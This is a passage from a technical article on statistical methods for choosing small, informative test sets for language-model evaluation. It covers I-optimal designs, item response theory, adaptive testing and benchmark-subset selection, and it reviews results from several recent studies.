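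The last row averages the variance over a prior distribution, here an equal chance of either pattern. This does almost as well as the locally optimal set, without the risk of relying on a wrong guess. Averaging won't always come this close, but a company that has only a vague idea of its assistant's weak points should average over several guesses instead of trusting one.

Atkinson and Woods describe other remedies. A minimax design protects against the worst coefficients in some range, but it can give up a lot of precision to cover a very unlikely case. In a cluster design, the experimenter draws many plausible sets of coefficients, finds the best design for each, and groups the chosen inputs into a few representative ones. In adaptive selection, experimenters run a few tests, update their guess at the coefficients, and then choose the next few tests.

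All of these errors are large-sample approximations, and the true errors can be larger for small test sets. In the backwards case, there is about a 28% chance that all 70 very long messages pass, which makes the estimated slope infinite. A ridge term prevents this by penalizing extreme coefficients.

Locally optimal designs remain the standard starting point. Yang, Chen and Yang (2026) also use them in *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, but warn that the designs become less efficient as the guessed coefficients move away from the true ones. They tested several designs on a food-packing experiment in which the outcome was whether liquid appeared in the package within a week. In this experiment, Li and Deng's I-optimal design was 81% efficient for estimating the coefficients, even though it was built for prediction, while their D-optimal design was 57% efficient.

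### Abilities in place of features

Everything so far describes requests by features and estimates coefficients for one assistant. If other language models have already answered the same items, their answers can provide the description. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, does this. Its common two-parameter form is

log odds of a pass = a(θ − b)

where θ is the language model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. Evaluators estimate a and b for every item from the answers of the source models. When a new language model arrives, they keep a and b fixed and estimate only θ.

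This is logistic regression with one unknown coefficient, θ, and one feature, a. The Fisher information from one item is therefore a²p(1 − p), and the variance of an unbiased estimate of θ cannot be less than one divided by the total information from all the items. An item's information peaks at a²/4, when its difficulty equals the language model's ability. An item with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information at its peak, 0.42 units if the language model's ability is one unit above or below the item's difficulty, and 0.07 units if the difference is two units.

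With a single ability, the average prediction variance is a constant divided by the total Fisher information, so the I-optimal set consists of the items with the most information at the assumed ability. D- and A-optimality pick the same items.

Multidimensional IRT gives each language model several abilities, such as mathematics and reading, and gives each item a loading vector k that specifies how much each ability counts. The Fisher information is then a matrix, a²p(1 − p)kk', and the choice of criterion matters again. Researchers on human testing have studied this choice for decades. *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes D- and A-optimal selection rules for exams. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) traces the A-optimal rule to a 1999 paper by Wim van der Linden. Both criteria are meant to make the ability estimates precise,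 whereas an evaluator who mainly wants to predict scores on other items needs I-optimality.

### A direct test of I-optimal selection

Krumdick and colleagues ran that test in April 2026, calling the criterion V-optimality. They chose it over several others because it performed best in preliminary experiments.

The dataset has 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks, including school mathematics, coding, law, chemistry and reading comprehension, and all 65 language models answered every item. One factor explains almost 70% of the variance in the answers, which is why a few items can predict so much. The predictor has three ability dimensions, one of which is a general ability that affects every item.

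To choose items, they first build what they call a prediction matrix. It is the sum of a²kk' over all the items whose results they want to predict, so it does the job of the moment matrix B. Let V be the current covariance matrix of the new language model's abilities, and let v = Vk for a candidate item. The candidate's score is

score = p(1 − p)a² · v'Bv / (1 + p(1 − p)a² · k'v)

This is the gain formula for greedy addition from the previous section, with the feature vector equal to a√(p(1 − p)) times k. The new factor, p(1 − p)a², is the item's Fisher information, leaving out direction, and it is small for items that the language model will almost certainly pass or fail. As before, v'Bv is large when the item shares uncertainty with many target items, and the denominator grows with the uncertainty about the item itself.

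A small example shows how this differs from counting Fisher information. Suppose the variance of a language model's mathematics ability is 1 and that of its reading ability is 0.2, because the model has already answered several reading items. The targets are one mathematics item and nine reading items, so B has 1 and 9 on its diagonal. Two candidate items, one for each ability, both have Fisher information p(1 − p)a² = 1, so they tie on that measure. The mathematics candidate scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the reading candidate scores 0.2² × 9/(1 + 0.2) = 0.3. The mathematics item is therefore the better choice, even though nine-tenths of the targets are about reading.

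The prediction matrix contains no p(1 − p) terms for the target items, so the criterion measures errors in log odds, but Krumdick and colleagues judged the results by errors in each task's percentage score. Li and Deng's matrix A would match that measure more closely, because it gives little weight to target items that the language model almost always passes or fails. The criterion also adds up the variances of single items, whereas a task score averages many items, so some of their errors cancel, and a criterion built for task averages might do better still.

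### How they split the data

In each of 20 random splits, 55 language models served as source models and ten as new ones. The method could fit its predictor using the source models' answers to every item. For the new models, it could draw items from some tasks and had to predict scores on others. The main comparison used 16 tasks for drawing items and 112 for prediction. The researchers also set aside 128 items per task to measure the true score, and no method saw the new models' answers to them.

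This is stricter than a common way to test shortened benchmarks, which also counts the chosen items towards the score being predicted. It also means that no method could reach zero error. If a language model's true success rate on a task is 70%, its score on 128 random items will typically differ from that by about three percentage points.

They compared their predictor with three others:

- the language model's average on the task's sampled items, pulled towards the source models' average
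- a separate ridge regression for each target task, which predicts the task's score from the answers to the chosen items
- one-dimensional IRT with selection by Fisher information

The rival ways to choose items included drawing them at random, taking equal numbers from each task, picking the cheapest, and using "anchor points", which are items near the centres of clusters of similar items.

### Adaptive results and fixed-set results

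Adaptive selection produced the figure given earlier, a mean absolute error below 7 percentage points after 16 items. Using eight times as many items, 128, lowered the error by only about one more point, to below 6. Some of the error was sampling noise in the true scores. Adaptive V-optimal selection consistently beat the other ways of choosing items for the same predictor. From about 64 items onwards, those other ways were no better than random draws.

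When the researchers instead chose all the items at once, as in a classical I-optimal design, one-dimensional IRT with Fisher information did about as well as V-optimal selection up to 32 items. V-optimal selection then did better until about 1,024 items, when the regressions overtook it. Krumdick and colleagues call the regressions a somewhat privileged baseline because each is fitted to a task known in advance. But an evaluator who always wants to predict the same few scores also knows the tasks in advance.

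Adaptive selection beat the fixed sets at every budget except the largest. The researchers chose the items in the one-dimensional fixed set for a language model of median ability, which makes the set a locally optimal design. These items are less informative for language models far from the median.

V-optimality's advantage also depends on predicting across many tasks. In a separate comparison, the methods drew items from a single task and predicted the score on that task's other items. Each method used its best way of choosing items. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

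| Items | Adjusted average | Regression | One ability, Fisher | Several abilities, V-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.17 | 10.20 | 8.93 | 8.53 |
| 16 | 8.52 | 6.33 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| 128 | 4.11 | 3.74 | 3.41 | 3.38 |

Here V-optimality and plain Fisher selection are practically tied. With 128 items, even the adjusted average is within a percentage point of the best method. The support company's log is more like one task than a set of 163 tasks, so the company's results should be closer to these.

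### Choosing cheaper items

The largest savings came from accounting for each item's cost. One table-reading item from a hard reasoning benchmark costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a typical question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's score by the average number of tokens the source models had used on it, counting an input token as half an output token. This cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000, compared with almost 400,000 for random selection.

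Always choosing the cheapest items did much worse, because many of them carried little information. The cost-aware rule picked many items from a reading-comprehension benchmark and from a miscellaneous-knowledge exam that needs only about 120 tokens per answer. It avoided the algebra problems that the ordinary V-optimal rule often chose.

The 22,000 tokens don't include the source models' answers to the target items, which the researchers used to estimate the items' difficulties and loadings. An evaluator can reuse these estimates for many future language models instead of collecting the answers again for each one.

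The language models in the study are also old by now. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A small follow-up tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using eight tasks to predict eight others, and the predictions were not noticeably less accurate with reasoning turned on. Most of the items were short questions with clear right answers, unlike a long conversation about a refund.

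### One ability per benchmark

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They applied it to six language models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. The method fits a separate one-dimensional IRT model to each of six benchmarks, using 102 source models, and always chooses the item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate.

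The most informative items change a great deal during training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they were very easy items at first and very hard ones by the end, so no small fixed set could suit both stages well.

Hofmann and colleagues measured how well each method's results on one benchmark predicted a language model's rank on another benchmark for the same skill, and how much the results jumped between consecutive saved versions of the model, relative to the overall change during training. They also scored randomly chosen items with IRT, which separates the effect of scoring from that of selection. Lower values are better in every column.

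| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Rank error, 500 items | Jumpiness, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT score | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, IRT score | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 |

With 100 items, most of the improvement in rank error comes from the scoring, which an evaluator can apply to any random sample if the source models have answered the items. By 500 items, the selection adds almost nothing to that improvement. But nearly all of the improvement in jumpiness comes from the selection, which matters to developers who want to know whether last week's training helped.

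The adaptive method also chose fewer mislabelled questions. On MMLU, an adaptive set contained 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 items. Strong language models are often marked wrong on questions with an incorrect answer key, so these questions have low discrimination and Fisher selection rarely selects them.

Krumdick and colleagues used several abilities for each model, but Hofmann and colleagues tried this within each benchmark and found no consistent improvement. They got worse results when they used a single ability for all six benchmarks. As the language model Amber trained, its answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, became less truthful, but its estimated ability rose. The shared ability hid the decline because it gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend of improvement. A support company could make the same mistake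 if it used general ability to predict how its assistant handles account security.

### Fixed or adaptive

The same experiments compare the adaptive method fairly directly with Metabench, an earlier method that uses Fisher information to choose one fixed, short list of items per benchmark. With about 143 items per benchmark each, Metabench had a rank error of 8.7 and the adaptive method had 8.6. Metabench's results fluctuated about three times as much, at 17.9 against 5.5. A fixed set of that size was therefore about as good for ranking language models but much worse for tracking small changes in one of them.

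A fixed set can do better if its items don't all target one ability level. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two ways to build a fixed set. The first ranks items by their Fisher information summed over the source models, which may leave the weakest and strongest models poorly covered if most of the others have middling ability. The second adds items one at a time, each time picking the item that most reduces the sum of the source models' standard errors. A model that the set covers badly has a large standard error, so an item that measures it well can reduce the sum more. This again averages over a prior, with the source models as the prior.

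The source models can also be earlier versions of the system being tested. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies one agent that its developers keep changing. The paper treats each earlier run as a test-taker, fits IRT to the results, and chooses a set of questions for later runs. The support company could do this after testing several versions of its assistant on a large pool of requests, but versions that fail the same requests would show little about which ones discriminate.

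The evidence for Fisher selection is mixed. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tests whether a subset of items can recover the ranking that language models get from the full set. Averaging Fisher information over the uncertainty in the item parameters beat using single best estimates in eight of ten configurations, at every subset size of 100 or more. But neither method reliably beat random selection at any size. The researchers attribute this to the full-set ranking they used as the truth, not to Fisher selection itself. But shortened benchmarks are often meant to recover that ranking, and random subsets did so just as well.

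Adaptive tests also have drawbacks. Fisher selection favors items that the language model passes about half the time, so a strong language model and a weak one can both get a raw score near 50%. Only their IRT ability estimates distinguish them, and any error in the item parameters carries over into those estimates. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that an adaptively chosen subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, so its scores need correcting. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that adaptive methods usually need items with known parameters, which may not exist for a new benchmark.

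Those parameters also go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that IRT gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no source model has solved. A language model stronger than every source model quickly reaches those items, and their difficulty parameters don't show which are harder. Because capabilities are improving so fast, evaluators would have to refit the parameters often.

An adaptive test can stop as soon as its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. For one language model on HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. That took around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. An evaluator using a fixed set has to choose the number of items before knowing how many will be needed.

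The support company can get part of this benefit without any source models. It could choose 100 requests by averaging over several guesses about its assistant's success rates, run them, refit the logistic regression, and choose the other 100 using the new estimates. The second batch would correct for a bad first guess. The main drawback is that the graders have to wait between batches.

A fixed test set allows a more precise comparison between two versions of the assistant, an advantage that better ability estimates don't replace. If both versions answer the same 200 requests, the difficulty of each request affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison. Suppose each version passes about 80% of the requests and their results differ on 5%. The standard error of the difference between their pass rates is then about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points if each version gets its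 own random set of 200. A company that mainly wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's should keep the test set fixed.

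## Choosing items that predict the rest

A fixed test set can also consist of whole benchmarks. A developer with a new language model may want its scores on 50 benchmarks but have money to run only five. Item response theory would first use the five results to estimate the model's abilities. A simpler method predicts the other 45 scores directly from those five, using how benchmark scores correlate across older language models.

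These correlations are strong. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) collected the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Two numbers per language model account for 90% of the variance in that table. Eight numbers per model are needed to account for the same share in a sparser table of 118 language models and 114 benchmarks, merged from nine leaderboards.

### From known scores to missing ones

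Suppose older language models average 60% on college chemistry, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 70% on high-school chemistry, with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between the two scores is 0.95. A new model scores 75% on college chemistry, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its predicted high-school chemistry score is 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425 standard deviations above average, or 81.4%. College chemistry scores don't explain 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of the variance in high-school chemistry scores, so the standard error of the prediction is 8 × √0.0975, or about 2.5 points.

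With several known scores, the source models supply a whole matrix R of correlations. Write A for the benchmarks the developer runs, and z for scores measured in standard deviations from the average. The predicted score on another benchmark j, and the variance left over, are

ẑⱼ = RⱼA R_AA⁻¹ z_A

variance left = 1 − RⱼA R_AA⁻¹ R_Aj

Here R_AA holds the correlations among the chosen benchmarks, and RⱼA holds their correlations with j. The first formula is the conditional mean of a Gaussian distribution, but it is also the best linear prediction for any distribution with these correlations. It therefore still applies to the MMLU scores, even though Smola rejected normality for every subject.

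### Explained variance and I-optimality

The explained variance of a set A is the total variance it removes from all N benchmarks. Each benchmark starts with a variance of 1, so the explained variance is N minus the sum of the remaining variances. At each step, a greedy search adds the benchmark that increases the explained variance most.

This is the ridge form of I-optimality in different notation. Suppose features f describe each benchmark, a language model's score on benchmark j is fⱼ'β, and the coefficients β differ between language models with variance σ²/λ each. If the developer runs the benchmarks in A with noise variance σ², the variance left over all N benchmarks is

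σ² f₁'(X'X + λI)⁻¹f₁ + … + σ² f_N'(X'X + λI)⁻¹f_N = N · σ² tr[(X'X + λI)⁻¹B]

where B is the average of ff' over the N benchmarks. That is N times the ridge criterion from earlier, with the list of benchmarks as the target distribution. Nobody has to write down the features, because the correlations between benchmarks already contain every product fᵢ'fⱼ that the calculation needs. Explained variance is the limit in which the noise goes to zero, which is reasonable for a score that averages hundreds of questions. Smola calls it Bayesian A-optimality, since it adds up the variances of the scores themselves. In terms of the coefficients behind the scores, it is I-optimality.

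If the correlations are right, explained variance also determines how well the predictions will do. R², the share of variance in the unselected scores that the predictions explain, equals

R² = (explained variance − k)/(N − k)

where k is the number of benchmarks run. Subtracting k removes the credit each chosen benchmark gets for predicting itself.

### Entropy and mutual information

Engineers who place sensors often use measures of information instead. One criterion maximises the entropy of the chosen scores, which measures their joint uncertainty. At each step, a greedy search for this maximum adds the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst. Another maximises the mutual information between the chosen and unchosen scores, which measures how much knowing one group reduces uncertainty about the other.

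Smola shows why both can go wrong with a toy suite of seven benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry subjects. Two others correlate weakly with chemistry, the sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the seventh is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. Suppose the chemistry subjects have correlations of 0.95 with each other and 0.2 with each of the two weakly related benchmarks. Those two are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the sixth.

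| Benchmark | Variance explained if picked first | Share of its variance that all the others predict | Its own variance after one chemistry pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry subject | 2.96 | 93% | 0.10 |
| A weakly related benchmark | 1.61 | 96% | 0.96 |
| The average of those two | 2.22 | 98% | 0.92 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

Maximizing explained variance selects a chemistry subject first and the average second, which together give an R² of 0.56 on the other five benchmarks. Under the entropy criterion, all the benchmarks tie for first choice. If chemistry is again chosen first, the outlier comes next because it has the most variance left. R² is then only 0.39, because the outlier's score doesn't help predict the other benchmarks.

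Mutual information starts with the average, because the others predict it best. In Smola's suite, the third subject chosen by mutual information is a second chemistry subject, which adds almost nothing to the first. A benchmark that others predict well can be a poor predictor itself. In the merged leaderboards, mutual information usually started with the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks seemed to predict 95% of that score's variance, but that score alone predicted the others with an R² of 0.170. MMLU's astronomy subject, usually the first choice when selecting by explained variance, reached 0.533.

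Both information criteria also use logarithms, so cutting a variance from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.5, even though the second cut reduces the squared error 50 times as much.

Smola's paper originally recommended mutual information because it beat entropy for small sets. That result came from rounding errors, which had broken a tie for entropy's first pick, and Smola has withdrawn the recommendation.

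### Facility location

Explained variance requires the inverse of R_AA, which magnifies errors when the correlations come from few language models. Facility location avoids the inverse by crediting each benchmark only with its best single substitute:

facility location = sum over all benchmarks j of the largest Rᵢⱼ among the chosen benchmarks i

Negative correlations count as zero. The name "facility location" comes from the problem of choosing where to open a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. In the toy suite, facility location gives the same first two items as explained variance.

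Facility location has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies to it. Suppose the best five benchmarks have a total of T. Adding all five to the benchmarks the greedy search has already chosen would bring the total to at least T. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close a fifth or more of the remaining gap to T. The greedy pick does at least as well, so each step leaves at most four-fifths of the gap. After five steps, at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original gap remains. For larger sets this fraction rises toward 1/e, about 37%, so the search always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total.

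Explained variance, like I-optimality in general, has no such guarantee, but greedy search came close to the best value when Smola compared it with trying every possible set of three items on four tables. On average, it reached at least 97.7% of the best value for explained variance and 98.8% for facility location. But a set that is nearly optimal for the estimated correlations can still predict badly if those estimates are wrong.

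### Results on 11 score tables

Smola tested the criteria on 11 tables of published scores. For each table, he repeatedly hid a tenth of the models, estimated the correlations from the rest, chose benchmarks, and predicted the hidden models' other scores. The results table shows the mean R² over 50 such splits with five chosen benchmarks. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than each benchmark's average. MTEB is a benchmark suite for text-embedding models, and BenchPress is a table of 83 language models and 49 benchmarks compiled from papers and model documentation.

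| Criterion | MMLU | MTEB | Merged leaderboards | BenchPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 | −0.085 |
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 | 0.053 |
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 | −0.059 |
| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 | −0.300 |
| Random choice | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 | 0.120 |

On MMLU, choosing the subjects deliberately rather than at random cuts the unexplained variance from 11% to 8%, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. Random choice does well because almost any five subjects are enough to estimate the few numbers that matter. The choice matters more when the developer can run only one benchmark, where R² is 0.860 with facility location and 0.751 with random choice.

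Facility location was significantly better than random choice in 16 of 32 comparisons, which covered all 11 tables and sets of three, five and ten benchmarks. There was no significant difference in the other 16. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six comparisons, by at most 0.005. Smola recommends facility location because it does about as well as explained variance, it has a guarantee, and people can check its selections by looking at which benchmarks each pick represents.

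### When the estimated correlations are wrong

The formula can overestimate how well the chosen items predict the rest. On BenchPress, it predicted an R² of 0.756 for the five benchmarks selected using explained variance, but the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average every time. On MMLU, the formula was accurate, with a predicted R² of 0.921 and an actual R² of 0.920.

Only a third of the BenchPress table is filled in, so few language models have scores on both benchmarks in any given pair. Hidden language models' missing scores on some of the chosen benchmarks account for only 0.185 of the shortfall. Most of it came from the estimated correlations. Estimating them more simply raised facility location's R² from 0.053 to 0.291, but this was still not significantly better than random choice, which reached 0.230 with the same estimates.

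Selection can also fail when there are too few source models. When Smola estimated the merged leaderboards' correlations from a tenth of the models, facility location's R² fell from 0.614 to 0.137, no better than random choice. On MMLU, where a tenth was still more than 500 language models, R² barely changed. A developer can check for this failure before relying on a selection by holding out some older language models, predicting their scores, and comparing the actual R² with the expected R².

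### Newer models and limited budgets

The chosen benchmarks have to work for language models that don't exist yet, so Smola also split three tables by date, using older models to choose five benchmarks and newer models to test the predictions. HELM Lite is a suite from Stanford, and the Open LLM Leaderboard is Hugging Face's public ranking.

| Table | Older models | Newer models | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Random |
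|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 |
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.647 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.655 |

These figures overstate how well every method predicts when newer models are better across the board. R² here compares a method's errors with those from predicting the older models' averages, so a method can raise its R² just by predicting higher scores overall. When the baseline is the newer models' own averages, facility location's R² on HELM Lite drops to 0.371. On a table from the research group Epoch AI, split at January 2025, it drops from 0.635 to −0.963, and no method gets above zero. Scores on five benchmarks in that table were enough to predict that the newer models were stronger overall, but not which of them would do well on which benchmark.

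A chosen set also covers only the targets the developer listed. When Smola left a whole type of benchmark out of the selection on MTEB and the merged leaderboards, the chosen set predicted that type no better than random benchmarks did. The support company should therefore add a new kind of request to the target distribution as soon as any assistant has scores on it, even if the test set stays the same.

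MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so limiting the number of questions is more realistic than limiting the number of subjects. With 1% of the questions, about 140, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it chose subjects by gain per question. When it ignored subject size, it reached 0.373, far below the 0.707 from random choice, because it favored large subjects that didn't fit the budget. Taking the smallest subjects first also worked very well, and slightly better than facility location at budgets of 2% to 5%. That advantage mostly disappeared once Smola added a fixed overhead for setting up each subject.

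Smola also compared running whole benchmarks with spreading the same number of questions at random across all 62 benchmarks in a suite. With 800 or more questions, whole benchmarks chosen by facility location predicted the 62 scores better. At 12,800 questions, their R² was 0.043 higher.

### Choosing prompts from their text

These methods need older scores, which a new benchmark or a private log of requests doesn't have. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply facility location to individual prompts using only text. They embed each prompt together with its reference answer or scoring criteria, and use similarity between embeddings in place of correlation between scores.

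Yao and colleagues keep only the strongest similarities for each prompt. If they kept them all, one central prompt would be somewhat similar to almost every other prompt, and later picks would add very little. They also set similarities between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which keeps the selection from concentrating on one benchmark.

They tested this on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, with answers from 18 language models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks cover five capabilities: tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. In each of three rounds, they used the scores of 12 models to decide how many similarities to keep, then tested the method on the other six. The method therefore uses a few scores for tuning, but not for choosing particular prompts.

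With 80 prompts chosen by I-optimal design, the average error in a capability score was 14.1% of its true value, compared with 21.3% for prompts chosen at random. If the true score is 60%, these are errors of about 8 and 13 points. With 200 prompts, the errors were 11.3% and 17.4%. Choosing the 80 hardest prompts gave an error of 69%, because the resulting scores were far too low.

The error in the overall score with 80 prompts was smaller, at 5.0% for facility location and 8.4% for random choice. One reason is that errors in different subjects can cancel. If a test set overstates a language model's coding score by ten points and understates its mathematics score by ten points, the average of the two scores is still correct.

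Some of the improvement over random choice may come from spreading the prompts across benchmarks. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, contain 42% of all the prompts, so a uniform draw of 80 would take about 34 from those two and miss many of the small benchmarks. Facility location still beat random choice when Yao and colleagues allowed similarities between benchmarks. Comparing facility location with a random sample of two or three prompts from every benchmark would show more clearly how much the embeddings contribute.

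### Too few language models to learn from

Yao and colleagues also tried representing each prompt by which language models passed it, as IRT does. They fitted these representations three times, each time to a different 12 of the 18 language models, and checked whether the same pairs of prompts looked similar each time. The rank correlation between fits ranged from 0.92 on one instruction-following benchmark to 0.30 on one tool-use benchmark. At 80 prompts, facility location had an overall error of 14.1% with these representations and 5.0% with text embeddings. At 200 prompts, the capability errors were about the same for both.

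Unrelated requests can often match by chance. Suppose the support company has run 12 earlier versions of its assistant on 10,000 requests, and each version has an independent 50% chance of passing each request. Two unrelated requests then have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting identical results from all 12 versions, so each request would have, on average, about 2.4 unrelated requests that look like perfect substitutes for it. Versions of one assistant also tend to fail in the same ways, so their results provide less information than results from 12 independent language models. With so few versions, the company would do better to describe requests by their text or by a few features.

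### How far to trust a predicted score

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) presents a larger version of the BenchPress dataset, with 84 language models, 133 benchmarks, and 2,604 scores, which are 23.3% of the possible ones. Its predictor, also called BenchPress, estimates the log odds of each score by adding an overall level, an offset for the language model, an offset for the benchmark, and a correction built from two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each language model's scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden scores.

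This result and Smola's on BenchPress use different tables, predictors and measures of error, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. A few large misses can push R² below zero without changing the median error. With a median error of 4.6 points, half of the predictions are off by more than that. Some of this error is unavoidable because the scores come from sources that test in different ways, and changing the testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points.

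Zeng and Papailiopoulos found five benchmarks, including the science exam GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, whose scores reduce the median error to 3.93 points. They chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. A harder test used 27 language models, each predicted only from models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, so part of that improvement is automatic. For a language model with 25 scores, revealing ten sets 40% of the errors to zero regardless of the predictor.

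Rankings are easier to get right. When two language models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, the predictions put them in the correct order 92.1% of the time. For all untied pairs, the figure was 83.8%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for conditions that make a single prediction more reliable. They found that it helps to have many scores for both the language model and the benchmark, as well as similar language models, closely related benchmarks and recent source models. They combine these conditions with the disagreement between several predictors to give each prediction a 90% interval and a probability that it can be trusted. They set the interval's width from errors on scores they already know, so it may be too narrow for a language model unlike the earlier ones.

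*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses language models' saved answers as well as their scores. The method can compare language models that have answered different questions. It measures how similar their answers are, giving more weight to pairs of similar questions, and places those that answer alike close together. It then predicts a language model's score from those of its five nearest neighbours. For each prediction, the researchers left out all other language models from the same developer.

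They tested this on 93 language models and 18 HELM tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. With one question per task, the mean absolute error was 0.137, compared with 0.292 for using the score on that question alone. With eight questions, the simple score was better, with an error of 0.092 compared with 0.109. A weighted average of the two was best, with an error of 0.073. So saved answers help most when new tests are scarce, and an evaluator can give more weight to the new results as they accumulate.

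When a language model had answered no questions from a task, using the answers helped mainly if there were few source models. With ten source models, Helm and colleagues' predictor had an error of 0.120, compared with 0.139 for a predictor like BenchPress that uses only scores. With all 93, the two errors were practically equal.

They made the gaps in their tables by deleting results at random, but real tables have gaps because developers choose which benchmarks to report. If developers tend to leave out benchmarks their language models do badly on, the remaining scores are too high, and so are the predictions based on them. Smola's method also assumes that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

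The four studies differ in what they count as an error.

| Study | What is predicted | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Smola | Score on each benchmark not run | Individual scores, pooled into one R² |
| Yao and colleagues, choosing prompts | Capability scores and the overall score | Averages only |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Each missing benchmark score | Median error of individual scores; order of pairs |
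| Helm and colleagues | Score on each task | Mean error of individual scores |

Even an individual score in this table is usually an average over many questions. None of the four papers tests whether a predictor can identify which prompts a language model will fail. The support company could use these methods to estimate its assistant's success rate on refunds from its results on other topics. To decide which refund requests to send to human staff, it would need a predictor for single requests, checked on requests that were not used to fit it.

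## When the prediction model is wrong

A predictor can have a very small average prediction variance and still be badly wrong. In the reactor example, the line fitted to batches at the two ends of the temperature range was 15 points too low in the middle. Four hundred more batches at the same two temperatures would not correct it. An evaluator who chooses prompts by I-optimality needs to know how large such errors could be and which test sets keep them small.

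### Variance plus squared bias

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, assumed that every fitted formula is wrong to some extent. They split the squared error of its predictions into the variance and bias described earlier. The cross term between the two averages out to zero, which leaves

average squared error = average prediction variance + average squared bias

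Take a feature x that runs from −1 to 1, with every value counting equally. Suppose the true average score is β₀ + β₁x + bx², but the evaluator fits a straight line. The number b measures how far the ends rise above the middle, apart from any slope. Suppose also that the tests lie symmetrically around zero, and let c be the average of x² over them. The line can't bend, so on average its constant comes out too high by bc, and the bias at x is b(c − x²). Since x² averages 1/3 over the range and x⁴ averages 1/5,

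average squared bias = b²[(c − 1/3)² + 4/45]

average prediction variance = (σ²/n)[1 + 1/(3c)]

With half the tests at each end, c is 1, the variance is 1.33σ²/n and the squared bias is 0.533b². A design with c = 1/3, the value for tests spread evenly over the range, has a variance of 2.00σ²/n and a squared bias of 0.089b². The second design has the lower total error when nb² exceeds 1.5σ².

Suppose x is the length of a support message, b is 10 percentage points, and a single score has a standard deviation of 40 points, as it does when the assistant passes 80% of the time. The second design then has the smaller typical error (the square root of the average squared error) with 24 or more tests. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points.

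| Tests | Half at each end | Same average x² as the range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 7.3 | 3.0 |

A larger budget therefore strengthens the case for representative inputs. If b were only 3 points, the company would need 267 tests before the second design became better.

Box and Draper also looked for the best compromise between the two designs. They used the square root of c to measure how widely a design spreads its runs. If only bias matters, the best spread is 0.58. If variance and bias contribute equally to the error, it is 0.62, and even if variance contributes four times as much as bias, it is only 0.72. If only variance matters, the runs should go as far out as possible. They concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two errors might do better to ignore variance.

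They proved a general version of the result for polynomials. If the fitted polynomial has degree d₁ and the true one has a higher degree d₂, the average squared bias is smallest when the runs have the same moments as the region up to order d₁ + d₂, whatever the neglected coefficients are. (The moments are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, and of products of different factors.) Least squares finds the formula that fits the runs best, and if the runs have the region's moments, that formula is also the best fit over the region, apart from noise. The remaining 0.089b² in the example is the error of the best possible straight line, so no choice of runs can reduce it.

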